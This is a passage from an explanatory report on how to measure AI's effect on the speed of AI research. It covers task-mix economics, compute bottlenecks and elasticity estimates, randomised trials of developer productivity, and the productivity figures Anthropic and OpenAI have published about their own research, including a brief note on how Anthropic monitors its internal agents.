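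The formula leaves out work that AI creates. If checking the agents' output adds 0.1 of the original project time, the total rises from 0.46 to 0.56 of that time and the speed-up falls from 2.2 to 1.8.

Measuring time per task also assumes that people do one task after another, but an engineer can supervise several agents at once. Say a task takes her 1.5 hours by hand and takes an agent 2 hours. AI has slowed her down if we look only at time per task. But if she runs three agents side by side, she finishes three tasks in 2 hours instead of 4.5, so her output per hour is 2.25 times as high. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) lists parallel work as a complication for any measure based on time per task.

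### How the choice of tasks changes the answer

Suppose a person does tasks A and B once each, at one hour apiece, and AI makes A 10 times faster. The same work now takes 1.1 hours instead of 2, a speed-up of 1.8. Because A now takes less time, the person starts doing ten As for each B. That takes 2 hours with AI and would take 11 without it, a speed-up of 5.5. The AI is equally good in both calculations, and only the mix of tasks differs. A time sheet wouldn't show the shift toward A, because A takes up half of the person's working time before and after.

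The 1.8 measures how much faster last year's plan would have been finished with AI, and the 5.5 measures how much longer this year's work would have taken without it. Neither figure measures how much more the person achieves, which depends on the value of the extra As. If every B needs exactly one A, a sensible person keeps the old mix and achieves 1.8 times as much. If the value of the work is √(A × B), so that each further A adds less, the best use of two hours is ten As and one B, which are worth √10 ≈ 3.2 times as much as before.

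The gain in value lies between the other two figures here, and METR (2026) explains when this holds in general:

speed-up on old tasks ≤ gain in value ≤ speed-up on new tasks

The calculation assumes that people divide their time to get the most value and know how much AI speeds up each task. Neither assumption is safe, since people who misjudge how much AI helps will also choose the wrong tasks. The gain on the old mix of tasks can also be much smaller than the gain on the new mix. In METR's example, an engineer divides an eight-hour day between documents, which take an hour each, and code changes, which take five hours without AI and one with it. The gain is 67 per cent on the old mix, 124 per cent in value and 200 per cent on the new mix.

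METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for a task that someone does only because AI has made it easy. An agent might take an hour to build a dashboard that would have taken a person forty hours, but the fortyfold speed-up is worth very little if the team would never have spent more than an hour on a dashboard. The same is true of extra ablations that a researcher runs only because they take no effort to set up.

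Published estimates also depend on assumptions about the mix of tasks. Tamkin and McCrory (2025) estimated that the Claude chatbot raises productivity across the economy by about 17 per cent. As METR describes the calculation, people regularly used Claude for tasks that make up 11 per cent of work, weighted by wages, and it cut the time for those tasks by 80 per cent. With p at 0.11 and s at 5, Amdahl's law gives a gain of just under 10 per cent. The 17 per cent estimate assumes that people shift some of their effort towards the tasks Claude speeds up. METR thinks even the true gain in value is probably below 17 per cent, because the 80 per cent time saving comes from requests people chose to give Claude and may not apply to other work in the same category.

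### Adding compute

Making people faster does not make a training run shorter. For this reason, Cunningham and colleagues expect research output to rise by less than the speed-up on human tasks. To estimate how much less, we need a formula for how labour L and experimental compute C together produce progress P. The simplest sets all three to 1 today and treats the two inputs as equally important:

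P = √(L × C)

Four times the labour with the same chips then gives √4 = 2 times the progress.

The equal weights are used for convenience, but in a competitive market each input's exponent should match its share of spending. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, guess that compute accounts for about two thirds of research spending at leading AI companies, which leaves an exponent of one third for labour. Four times the labour would then give 1.6 times the progress, and doubling progress would take eight times the labour.

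With either set of weights, enough labour can make up for any shortage of chips. Economists who doubt this use a CES function, short for "constant elasticity of substitution":

P = (½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ

The elasticity σ is the percentage by which a company changes its ratio of compute to labour when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. At σ = 1 the formula reduces to the square root. Below 1, the scarcer input sets a ceiling. If σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula becomes

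P = 1 / (0.5/L + 0.5/C)

If computing makes up half of the work and AI can't speed it up, four times the labour gives a speedup of 1/(0.125 + 0.5) = 1.6, and even unlimited labour gives only 1/0.5 = 2. This calculation has the same form as Amdahl's law.

| Elasticity σ | 4 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 2.3 | 35 | No ceiling |
| 1 (square root) | 2.0 | 10 | No ceiling |
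| 0.83 | 1.9 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 0.71 | 1.8 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2 |

At four times the labour, the results in all five rows are between 1.6 and 2.3, so for the gains that companies report today, the choice of elasticity matters less than whether those gains are real. At 100 times the labour, the results range from 2 to 35.

### The dispute over compute limits

Researchers at Epoch AI were sceptical that a software-only acceleration would last. They cited an estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing. If AI research were similar, they argued, the acceleration would fade before algorithms became ten times as efficient.

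Tom Davidson disagrees in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He calculates that the manufacturing figure implies a ceiling of about 6 times today's speed, and that estimates from across the economy imply ceilings from about 2 to 100 times. He considers any ceiling below 10 implausible for AI research, so he puts ρ between −0.2 and 0. That range implies an elasticity of at least 0.83 and a ceiling of at least 32.

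Davidson objects that those estimates come from industries where the ratio of workers to equipment changed only about twofold, while automated research could change it by many powers of ten. This is a good reason to distrust the estimates, but it doesn't show that the true elasticity is higher. His stronger point is that the estimates count additional workers, while AI systems could also be better or faster workers. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher were as good as a company's best, and their median answer was six times.

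Davidson also argues that research needs experiments rather than compute as such, and that more efficient algorithms let the same chips run more experiments. A sceptic can reply that only experiments close to full size count, and MiniMax's trouble with sliding-window attention supports this for architectures. Davidson answers that companies can run far fewer near-full-size experiments than ten years ago, because training runs have grown faster than the supply of chips, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. This is good evidence against a rigid limit. But the number of researchers also grew over that decade, so extra labour may have made up for some of the lost experiments, and nobody has measured how much labour it takes to replace one.

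The weakest step is the choice of ρ. Davidson partly infers it from the ceiling he finds plausible after talking to AI researchers, so it can't also be evidence for that ceiling. The ceilings are also sensitive to the assumption of equal weights. Raising compute's weight from one half to two thirds lowers the ceiling based on the manufacturing estimate from 5.7 to 2.8.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute from wages, staff numbers and compute prices for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. In the baseline calculation, this gives an elasticity of 2.58, so labour could easily replace compute.

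The other calculation counts experiments near the size of a company's largest models. These became more expensive relative to staff because the models grew so fast, but companies did not cut back on them. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. The economic model does not allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra large experiments.

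The data are too limited to choose between these extremes. There are only 27 observations, each for one company in one year, and some wages come from job postings and salary websites. Whitfill and Wu also had no figures for research compute, so they set it at one third of training compute for every company and year. That assumption keeps the number of near-full-size experiments constant, but this is one of the two inputs whose effect they wanted to estimate. They warn that the second result could be badly wrong if the ratio changed.

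Ho and Whitfill show that compute can matter even if it puts no ceiling on progress. If compute has a weight of two thirds and research labor a weight of one third, holding compute fixed cuts the return from adding AI researchers to a third of the usual estimate. All of their estimates then fall below the level needed for a self-sustaining loop.

Forecasts of rapid acceleration are less confident than they are reputed to be. Davidson gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that software alone could raise effective training compute 100,000-fold in under a year. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) consider a smaller jump, assuming that AI has fully automated AI research. They estimate about a 60 per cent chance of more than three years of progress in less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance of more than ten. In its note on the economics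 of self-improvement, METR calls the effect of more capable models on algorithmic progress the most uncertain relationship in the self-improvement loop.

### An experiment that could measure it

Better evidence would come from an experiment inside an AI company. The company would set a list of research goals before anyone knows which teams will have AI. Each goal has to name a result, such as "reach this loss with 5 per cent less compute" or "find out why the model fails on long texts", because scoring teams on tasks would reward activity even if it produced no result. Half the goals could come from plans made before coding agents existed and half from current plans, so that the experiment covers both the old and the new mix of work.

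Teams are randomly assigned to work with or without AI, and all get equal staff, time and chips for experiments. Graders score the results without knowing which teams had access to AI, and they retest promising changes in larger models. The effect of AI is the number of useful results per researcher in the teams with AI, divided by the same figure for the teams without it.

AI agents also run on chips, so an experiment that gives teams "equal compute" has to specify whether the agents' use counts towards a team's budget. If it doesn't, the experiment measures what AI adds when the agents' compute is provided in addition to that budget. If it does, the experiment tests whether chips are better used for agents or for training runs, which is the choice a company has to make.

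Ho and Whitfill propose also allocating compute budgets at random, which would help to settle the dispute about chips. Cunningham and colleagues would randomise both labour and compute. Since this is expensive, they suggest using AI labour in place of human labour or, cheaper still, asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

Doubling the labour is too small a change to distinguish between values of σ. With equal weights, it gives 1.41 times the progress if σ is 1 and 1.33 times if σ is 0.5, and no manager can judge research that finely. Ten times the labour gives 3.2 times the progress if σ is 1 and 1.8 times if σ is 0.5. An experiment could detect that difference, but few managers have seen a team grow tenfold while using the same chips.

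Recruiting a control group to work without AI would be hard. METR (2026) found that more and more software developers declined to join a trial because they did not want to work without AI. Those who agree may be the people AI helps least. A company could order its staff to take part, but they may be out of practice at working without AI. They would also still use code, tools and datasets that AI had helped to make, so the comparison would understate AI's total effect.

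Choosing the goals creates a bias in the other direction. Graders need clear criteria, and *We need to get serious about uplift studies* points out that tasks with clear criteria tend to be those models do best, partly because companies train models on them. Tasks also lose relevance over time. For example, engineers spent many hours building standard parts of web pages by hand until Claude Sonnet 3.5 largely automated that work. A six-month trial could also produce a precise result for a model that the company has already replaced.

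The experiment would have to be large as well, because research results vary so much. Suppose that projects with the same resources typically differ by a factor of nearly three in either direction from the middle, a standard deviation of 1 on a logarithmic scale. By the usual statistical standards (a 5 per cent significance level and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect), the number of projects needed in each group is about

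n = 15.7 / (ln k)²

where k is the ratio the experiment has to detect. Telling a doubling from no effect takes about 33 projects per group. Telling a doubling from a gain of 1.5 takes about 190, and few companies have 380 comparable research projects to spare.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 metrics for tracking automation and its effects, including controlled comparisons of people and AI, staff surveys, how researchers spend their time, and the share of research spending that goes to capital rather than labour. They recommend using several together because none is perfect. METR used 5,305 transcripts of its technical staff's work with a coding agent to estimate an upper bound on productivity gains. The transcripts cover only the tasks staff chose to give the agent, so a speed-up calculated from them is likely to exceed the gain across all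 their work.

### Why a doubling is hard to verify

A company might promise stronger safeguards once AI causes a sustained doubling of its rate of progress, and Anthropic has already had to judge whether it has passed such a threshold. Judging this requires a reliable figure for the normal rate. If algorithmic efficiency normally triples each year, doubling the rate means tripling it twice in a year, a ninefold gain. But Cunningham and colleagues cite two estimates for the whole training process, 3.5 and 10 times a year, and on a logarithmic scale the second rate is 1.8 times the first. Switching from the method with the lower estimate to the one with the higher could therefore make progress appear to have almost doubled in speed.

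Establishing that AI caused the change is harder still, because other inputs are growing too. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff at the leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. Suppose a company's models gained 10 points a year on some index and now gain 20. If the extra chips and staff alone would have raised the gain to 14, AI has raised the rate by a factor of about 1.4, which is below the threshold. AI can also double the rate without any visible change. If ideas have become so hard to find that progress would have slowed to 5 points a year without AI, a company still gaining 10 has reached the threshold.

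Waiting until the increase is "sustained" helps with random variation, since a company that releases three major models a year has only three data points after twelve months. But waiting doesn't show what would have happened without AI, and it delays the safeguards until the faster progress has lasted a year or more.

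## Trials and field studies of AI-assisted work

An experiment on research output would have to take place inside an AI company. Outside researchers have mostly studied programmers, whose tasks are short enough to time and whose work leaves detailed records.

### The 2025 trial

In early 2025, METR ran the best-known randomised trial of AI-assisted work, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025). It recruited 16 experienced open-source developers and paid them $150 an hour. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, from a project they already worked on, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none, and most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI,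 running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers completed 246 tasks, averaging about two hours each.

Earlier field studies counted lines of code or submitted changes. AI can raise those counts without more work getting done, by writing longer code or splitting one change into several. In this trial, the developers defined each task before random assignment, and the trial measured how long they took to finish it.

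| | Change in time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

The tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent, so the task speed-up was 1/1.19, or about 0.84. After weeks of working both with and without AI, the developers still believed that it had saved them a fifth of their time. They misjudged the effect of AI even though they could predict fairly well which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it.

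Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes and found some evidence for five. The developers knew their projects very well, having worked on them for five years on average, and the projects were large, averaging over a million lines of code. The AI tools lacked the developers' unwritten knowledge and were unreliable, so developers accepted fewer than 44 per cent of their suggestions. Over-optimism may also have led developers to use AI where it didn't help.

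The slowdown is now mainly of historical interest because it was measured in 16 people working on unusually demanding projects, with models that have since been replaced by much better ones. The developers' mistaken belief about their speed still matters because many later figures are based on people's reports of their own speed.

### The follow-up

In August 2025 METR began a second trial with newer tools, involving 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. Returning developers took 18 per cent less time on tasks with AI (with an interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more), and new developers took 4 per cent less (from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more). Both intervals include no effect, and METR considers the data an unreliable guide to the true speedup, which is probably larger.

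One reason is that some developers refused to join a trial in which they would have to do half their work without AI. Those who joined could choose which tasks to submit, and 30 to 50 per cent said they had held some back to avoid doing them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

Suppose a developer has ten jobs of an hour each. AI makes no difference to seven of them and cuts the other three to 12 minutes each, so it saves her 24 per cent of her time. If she submits the seven and only one of the three to the trial, the measured saving will be 10 per cent.

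METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, so developers gave up less money by refusing. One developer completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Others worked on something unrelated while an agent ran, and then had trouble saying how long the task had taken them.

METR thinks these problems affected a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias. But the missing developers are probably the heaviest users of AI, who most resemble the staff of an AI company. METR is considering shorter trials with better pay, and trials with fixed tasks. It could also assign each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI. Developers would then have no reason to hold back particular tasks, but more of them would refuse to take part, and the trial would be worse at detecting an effect.

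### Perceived and measured gains

A survey avoids the problem of refusals because nobody has to work without AI. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including 71 researchers and 129 academics and PhD students. The median respondent said they worked 3 times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much AI increased the value of their work, the median answer was 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question.

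METR asked respondents how long it would have taken them to deliver equally valuable work without AI, and what fraction of the value they would have produced without it. It meant the two questions to be equivalent, so that someone who would have needed twice as long would also have produced half the value. The answers differed noticeably, which is a reason to treat them with caution.

Respondents also estimated a median gain of 1.3 times for March 2025, the middle of the trial in which METR measured a slowdown. The survey covered different people doing different work, so both results could be right, but respondents had no better way of checking their impressions than the developers in the trial had. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. Knowing about the trial may have made them more accurate, or it may have led them to overcorrect. METR also examined seven people who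 had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. In the two cases where it could inspect public work, it was confident that the respondent had overstated the gain.

In the 2025 trial, the developers believed AI had changed their speed by a factor of 1.25 (1/0.80), but the measured factor was 0.84, so they overestimated it by a factor of about 1.5. METR knows of no other study that has compared beliefs and measurements for the same people and the same quantity, and the overestimate could be quite different with current agents. Dividing a self-reported figure like Anthropic's fourfold gain by 1.5 would therefore not be a reliable correction.

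### A company that tried to double its output

Researchers can use company records to study productivity without recruiting volunteers or relying on guesses. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their productivity with AI within a year. The measure was merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for review, and merging adds it to the shared code.

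The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer submitted 21.2 a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. To find out how much of this came from AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using it, and allowed for changes that affected everyone in the same month:

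log y = a + m + β₁ · (uses AI) + β₂ · log(1 + U)

Here y is the number of a developer's pull requests in a month, a is that developer's usual level, m is the month's effect on everyone, and U is the number of lines AI had written for that developer by the end of the previous month. At April 2026 levels of use, starting to use AI adds 0.11 to the logarithm and accumulated use adds 0.27. The main estimate is therefore 1.46 times the output (e^0.38). Most of the gap between 1.46 and 2.09 is a rise that the company's developers shared, whatever its cause.

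The true effect could be above or below 1.46. If better models helped everybody in the same month, the calculation treats that gain as an effect of the month and leaves it out of the estimate. But a developer who produces more for any reason will also have AI write more lines, so higher output may cause some of the "accumulated use" rather than result from it. Two stricter methods, which compare new users only with people who had not yet started, give average gains of 14 and 18 per cent, neither significant at the 5 per cent level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with use.

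Because the company's target was the number of pull requests, engineers had a reason to split their work into more of them. The researchers found little sign of this. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, new features and bug fixes increased faster than the total, and extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. The larger size is weaker evidence than it seems, because AI tends to write more code for the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, developers using AI wrote 47 per cent more lines per hour of forecast work.

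The gain also depended on the age of the code. In repositories (code collections) created since 2022, starting to use AI raised output by 44 per cent. In older ones, the increase was 12 per cent and not statistically significant. This fits METR's trial, which used large projects that were ten years old on average.

Output grew much faster than the capacity to review it. The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests with 1.5 times as many reviewers, and handed much of the checking to software:

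| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it fell from 91 to 85 per cent, so the unmerged share rose from 9 to 15 per cent. The share of pull requests that undo an earlier change fell slightly. Neither figure is a good measure of quality once people look at less of the code, because someone has to notice a fault before they can reject or undo it. Quality did not suddenly collapse, but the records don't cover outages or how hard the new code will be to maintain.

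The company was a favourable case because it had many new repositories and did not limit spending on AI tools. Its monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026. He and colleagues therefore treat their estimate as an upper bound for the industry. Even so, the study is strong evidence that coding agents save some time in real work.

### From code to finished software

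*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) also covers the stages of product development after a pull request is merged, using data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. The three economists matched each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because many current "non-users" may be using AI privately. The table gives output after developers adopted all three types of tool studied: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

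| Output | Multiple of the level without the tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (published versions) | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180 per cent and releases by 30 per cent after developers adopted AI coding tools. The developers chose when to adopt the tools, perhaps at the start of a busy period, which could inflate these figures. As a check, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to coding tools without AI. A general increase in activity would not explain why the gain is smaller for releases than for commits.

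Their explanation is that each stage combines the output of the previous one with human effort, and that more of one is a poor substitute for the other. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which is lower than any value in the earlier table for labour and compute. If AI multiplies the output of one stage by A and people put the same effort as before into the next, the output of that next stage grows by

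G = (θ · A⁻³ + 1 − θ)^(−1/3)

where θ is the percentage by which output rises when the previous stage supplies 1 per cent more. Take θ = 0.5 as an example. If A is 2.8, G is 1.24. If A is infinite, G is still only 1.26. A better code generator would then be almost useless until somebody sped up the next stage. The formula is too strict for real teams, because developers can spend the time they save on writing code on reviewing it, but it accounts for a large gain shrinking so quickly.

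Some of the loss happens at review. According to METR's *Notes*, project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of recent agents' code changes that passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark.

Release counts are a flawed measure because one release may contain far more new work than another, so Demirer and colleagues also checked whether people used the software. Since mid-2025 the number of new apps has risen sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, somewhat in Google Play, and hardly at all on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, has not risen in any of the four. The new apps may be poor, or users may be slow to find them; the data don't show which. People also have limited time for apps, so total use could stay flat even if the new ones were better.

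### How far research resembles software

Research goes through similar stages, from code to experiments to the few results worth adding to the main training run. If gains shrink from stage to stage as they do in software, a team that runs 2.8 times as many experiments may find only slightly more improvements. But the figure of 1.3 can't be assumed to hold for research, which differs from software in ways that could make the final gain smaller or larger.

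There are reasons to expect AI assistance to speed up research less than software development. Researchers also have to choose ideas and analyse results, and they write code to test ideas rather than to deliver it as a product. Faster coding does not shorten the training runs those tests require.

On the other hand, much research code is new and only needs to last as long as the experiment, which makes it more like the repositories where He and colleagues found the largest gains. An AI company can also use a faster kernel as soon as it works, without finding customers for it. And research results vary so much in importance that one new training method may matter more than a thousand small fixes. A count of finished projects could therefore miss a change in the pace of progress, or even move in the opposite direction.

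### Studies of researchers themselves

A search of work published up to November 2026 found no trial that randomly assigned AI researchers to do original research with or without AI. The nearest controlled evidence is a small randomised experiment in *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), in which people tried to reproduce the results of 20 machine learning and social science papers with or without an AI agent. Those with an agent took less than half as long. This probably understates the difference, because a fifth of the attempts without an agent were unfinished at the three-hour limit, while everyone with an agent finished.

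The same paper reports that the best agent, working alone, solved all 39 tasks in a benchmark of this kind of work. Nadgir and colleagues nevertheless measured a speed-up of only about two for people using such an agent. The benchmark uses papers whose code is already known to run, and papers outside it are messier. People presumably also spend time explaining the task, waiting and checking the answer. Reproducing a paper is also a limited part of research, because the question, the experimental design and the code already exist.

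Sankaran and Banerjee (2026), in *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI*, observed people doing original research but had no comparison group. Twelve applied AI researchers at Microsoft worked in three teams, each with 100 minutes and several AI tools to produce an empirical paper. All three teams found that AI produced material faster than they could evaluate it. Observers logged 33 uses of AI. The teams accepted one result unchanged and modified five. The observers recorded no decision for the other 27, possibly because they were too busy to write it down. One team stopped using AI to design its experiment.

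The twelve people in Sankaran and Banerjee's study had 100 minutes to write a paper, so they would probably have cut corners without AI too. Nobody scored the papers, so there is no way to tell whether AI made them better or worse. The study is useful mainly as a description of how a team can fail to keep up with its AI tools.

Public code lets outsiders study AI developers over a longer period. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 179 prominent AI developers and 45 larger organisations with AI projects. By the end of the period, 17 per cent of their pull requests contained traces of AI use, which is a minimum because AI often leaves no trace. People other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests without such traces, and the share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with traces. That gap disappears when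 the figures are weighted by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it. The data do not measure productivity, and the code that companies use to train their best models is mostly private.

No one has yet run the experiment described earlier, in which research teams are randomly assigned to work with or without AI and graders score their results without knowing which teams had it. One registered trial has a similar design but studies another field. *Evaluating an AI-Powered Research Development Tool for Academic Productivity and Well-being* (2026) will randomly assign participants, mainly PhD students and junior female economists, and is due to end in June 2028.

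## What AI companies measure inside their own research

AI companies have records that outside researchers lack, and in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began to publish figures from them. Most of these figures cover how much work agents do, and only a few how fast the models improve.

| Published figure | What it counts | Who judged it | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Claude wrote over 80% of merged code | Lines of code | Automatic count | Who writes the code |
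| Anthropic: 8 times as much code per engineer | Lines merged per day | Automatic count | Output per person, by volume |
| Anthropic: 4 times the output | Estimates from 130 staff | The staff themselves | Output per researcher |
| Anthropic: Claude "leads" 26% of AI research and development | Work described in internal records | Anthropic's own models | Who does the work |
| OpenAI: 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday | Hours that agents ran | Automatic count | An input to research |
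| OpenAI: record number of experiments per experimenter | Experiments run | Automatic count | Output per researcher, by volume |
| Anthropic: models improve 1.9 times as fast | Benchmark scores | METR, from Anthropic's data | Rate of progress |

### Code written by Claude

By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged, up from a few per cent before the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Anthropic counts lines of production code that its software can trace to Claude. Its leaders have publicly estimated 90 per cent or more, but their estimates include scripts and experimental code. The lower figure probably understates Claude's share, because the tracing misses some of Claude's lines and the remaining code includes lines generated by other programs. Chan and colleagues give an older figure of 50 per cent for Google.

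The share of code that AI writes does not measure how fast engineers produce code. An engineer who used to write 100 lines a day might now write 20 while Claude writes 80. Claude's share is then 80 per cent, but the total is unchanged. If she still writes 100 lines and Claude adds 400, Claude's share is also 80 per cent, but the total is five times as large.

The eightfold rise in code per engineer fills this gap, though Anthropic calls it "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to estimate the true gain. Kwa (2026) finds that if each line of code is as useful as before 2025 and no wordier, a researcher's total output more than doubles in every model he tried. Some of his colleagues disagree.

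In a simpler model than Kwa's, research output is (code)^a × (other work)^(1−a), with the other work held constant. Eight times the code doubles output if a is one third, but multiplies it by only 1.5 if a is one fifth. The gain also depends on how wordy the code is. If Claude uses twice as many lines for the same job, an eightfold increase in lines is really a fourfold increase in code, and with a at one third, output rises by a factor of 1.6 instead of 2. METR's 2025 trial gives reason to worry about this, because developers in it wrote noticeably more code for the same work when they used AI.

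### What Anthropic's staff report

The fourfold figure comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 employees across Anthropic's research teams. They compared their output using Claude Mythos Preview to what they would have produced without any AI model, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. That restriction is sensible because it excludes tasks that people do only because AI has made them easy. By METR's reasoning about task mixes, an accurate answer would, if anything, understate the gain in value. But Anthropic expects that the true gain was somewhat lower than reported, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question and developers are known to overestimate how much AI helps them.

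Anthropic also gives an example of work that this wording excludes. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years, but nobody would have spent that long on them.

According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic employees with access to the most capable internal model reported on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. The new figure comes from interviews and informal polls on Slack, the company's chat system. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considers the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and because one person's gain is not the same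 as a gain for the company.

METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier staff survey, which Anthropic used in its February 2026 risk report, for its sample size, its framing and the lack of fine distinctions in its questions. A poll with such faults can still be useful if the company asks the same people the same question each time, because a constant bias would cancel out of the trend. Informal polls with changing respondents lack this safeguard.

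### The R&D Automation Index

In September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype "R&D Automation Index", which rates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude does. It uses Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5, on which level 3 is "collaborates" and level 4 is "leads", where Claude does most of a task while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at level 3 or above, mostly at level 3. None had reached level 5, at which Claude would do everything from finding a problem to deploying the solution.

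Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other work records, and its post notes that its own models made the ratings. This could bias the ratings in Claude's favour, but the low figure for February is good evidence that the grader does not often mistake ordinary work for work that Claude led. If it had done so for even a tenth of ordinary work, and Anthropic rated both months in the same way, the February figure would have been about 10 per cent.

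A more serious worry is that employees may have become more likely between February and August to mention Claude's part in a project, which would have raised the index even if the work had not changed. Decisions that people make in conversation also leave fewer records than the work of an agent that logs everything it does.

The total amount of work can change too. Suppose people did 100 tasks in February and Claude led none. In August, people did the same 100 tasks in the same way, and Claude led 35 new ones. Claude's share rose to 35/135, or 26 per cent, although it took over none of the people's work. Distinguishing this from a real transfer of work would require rating a fixed list of tasks in both months.

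Anthropic also reported that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform. Monitoring software checks every action before an agent carries it out, and a separate system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automatic review. About 50 of those transcripts reach a person each week.

### Agent-workdays and experiments at OpenAI

OpenAI measures its agents' work in "agent-workdays", each equal to eight hours of an agent running. The company, quoted in Fortune (2026), says its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays "for every workday of human labor" by mid-August 2026. In June, the agents' total was still below the human total. The unit does not measure results, so an agent that spends eight hours repeating a mistake counts as much as one that finds a serious bug.

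The increase has continued. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) gives 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per calendar day for October, 11 times as many as in May. Because calendar days include weekends, that is about 8 per working day for someone who works five days a week, so the rise from August was probably larger than the difference between the two published numbers.

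Agent usage also rose in dollar terms. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher's usage was worth $2,400 a day in October, up from $1,500 in September and a little over $600 in mid-August. At the 90th percentile, it reached $23,000 a day. These are list prices, not OpenAI's own costs, and researchers who don't have to pay them have little reason to economise.

Experiment counts are closer to research output. In August, the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest in records going back to January 2025. OpenAI notes that compute also became more plentiful over the period, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). If a researcher gets twice as many chips and runs twice as many experiments, the extra chips alone could explain the increase. Researchers could also run more experiments by making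 each one smaller. OpenAI would have to publish the number and size of experiments for a given amount of compute before anyone could estimate the agents' contribution.

OpenAI sorted its agents' activity into the six phases of research that Epoch AI had defined. Use grew in all six between January and August, but code for research and infrastructure was by far the largest category, and high-level planning remained rare. We would expect this pattern if people decide what to do and agents build it. But the data may exaggerate the difference between coding and planning, because a decision to abandon a project can take one sentence, while a kernel takes hundreds of lines.

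Researchers used to ask colleagues for technical help in an internal chat channel, and traffic there has declined. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* adds that one team reportedly closed its human-staffed support sessions altogether. The decline in traffic may be more trustworthy than more obvious statistics, because people are unlikely to stop asking colleagues for help just to improve a published number. However, it is evidence about debugging and provides little information about how researchers choose experiments.

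### How often OpenAI's agents succeed

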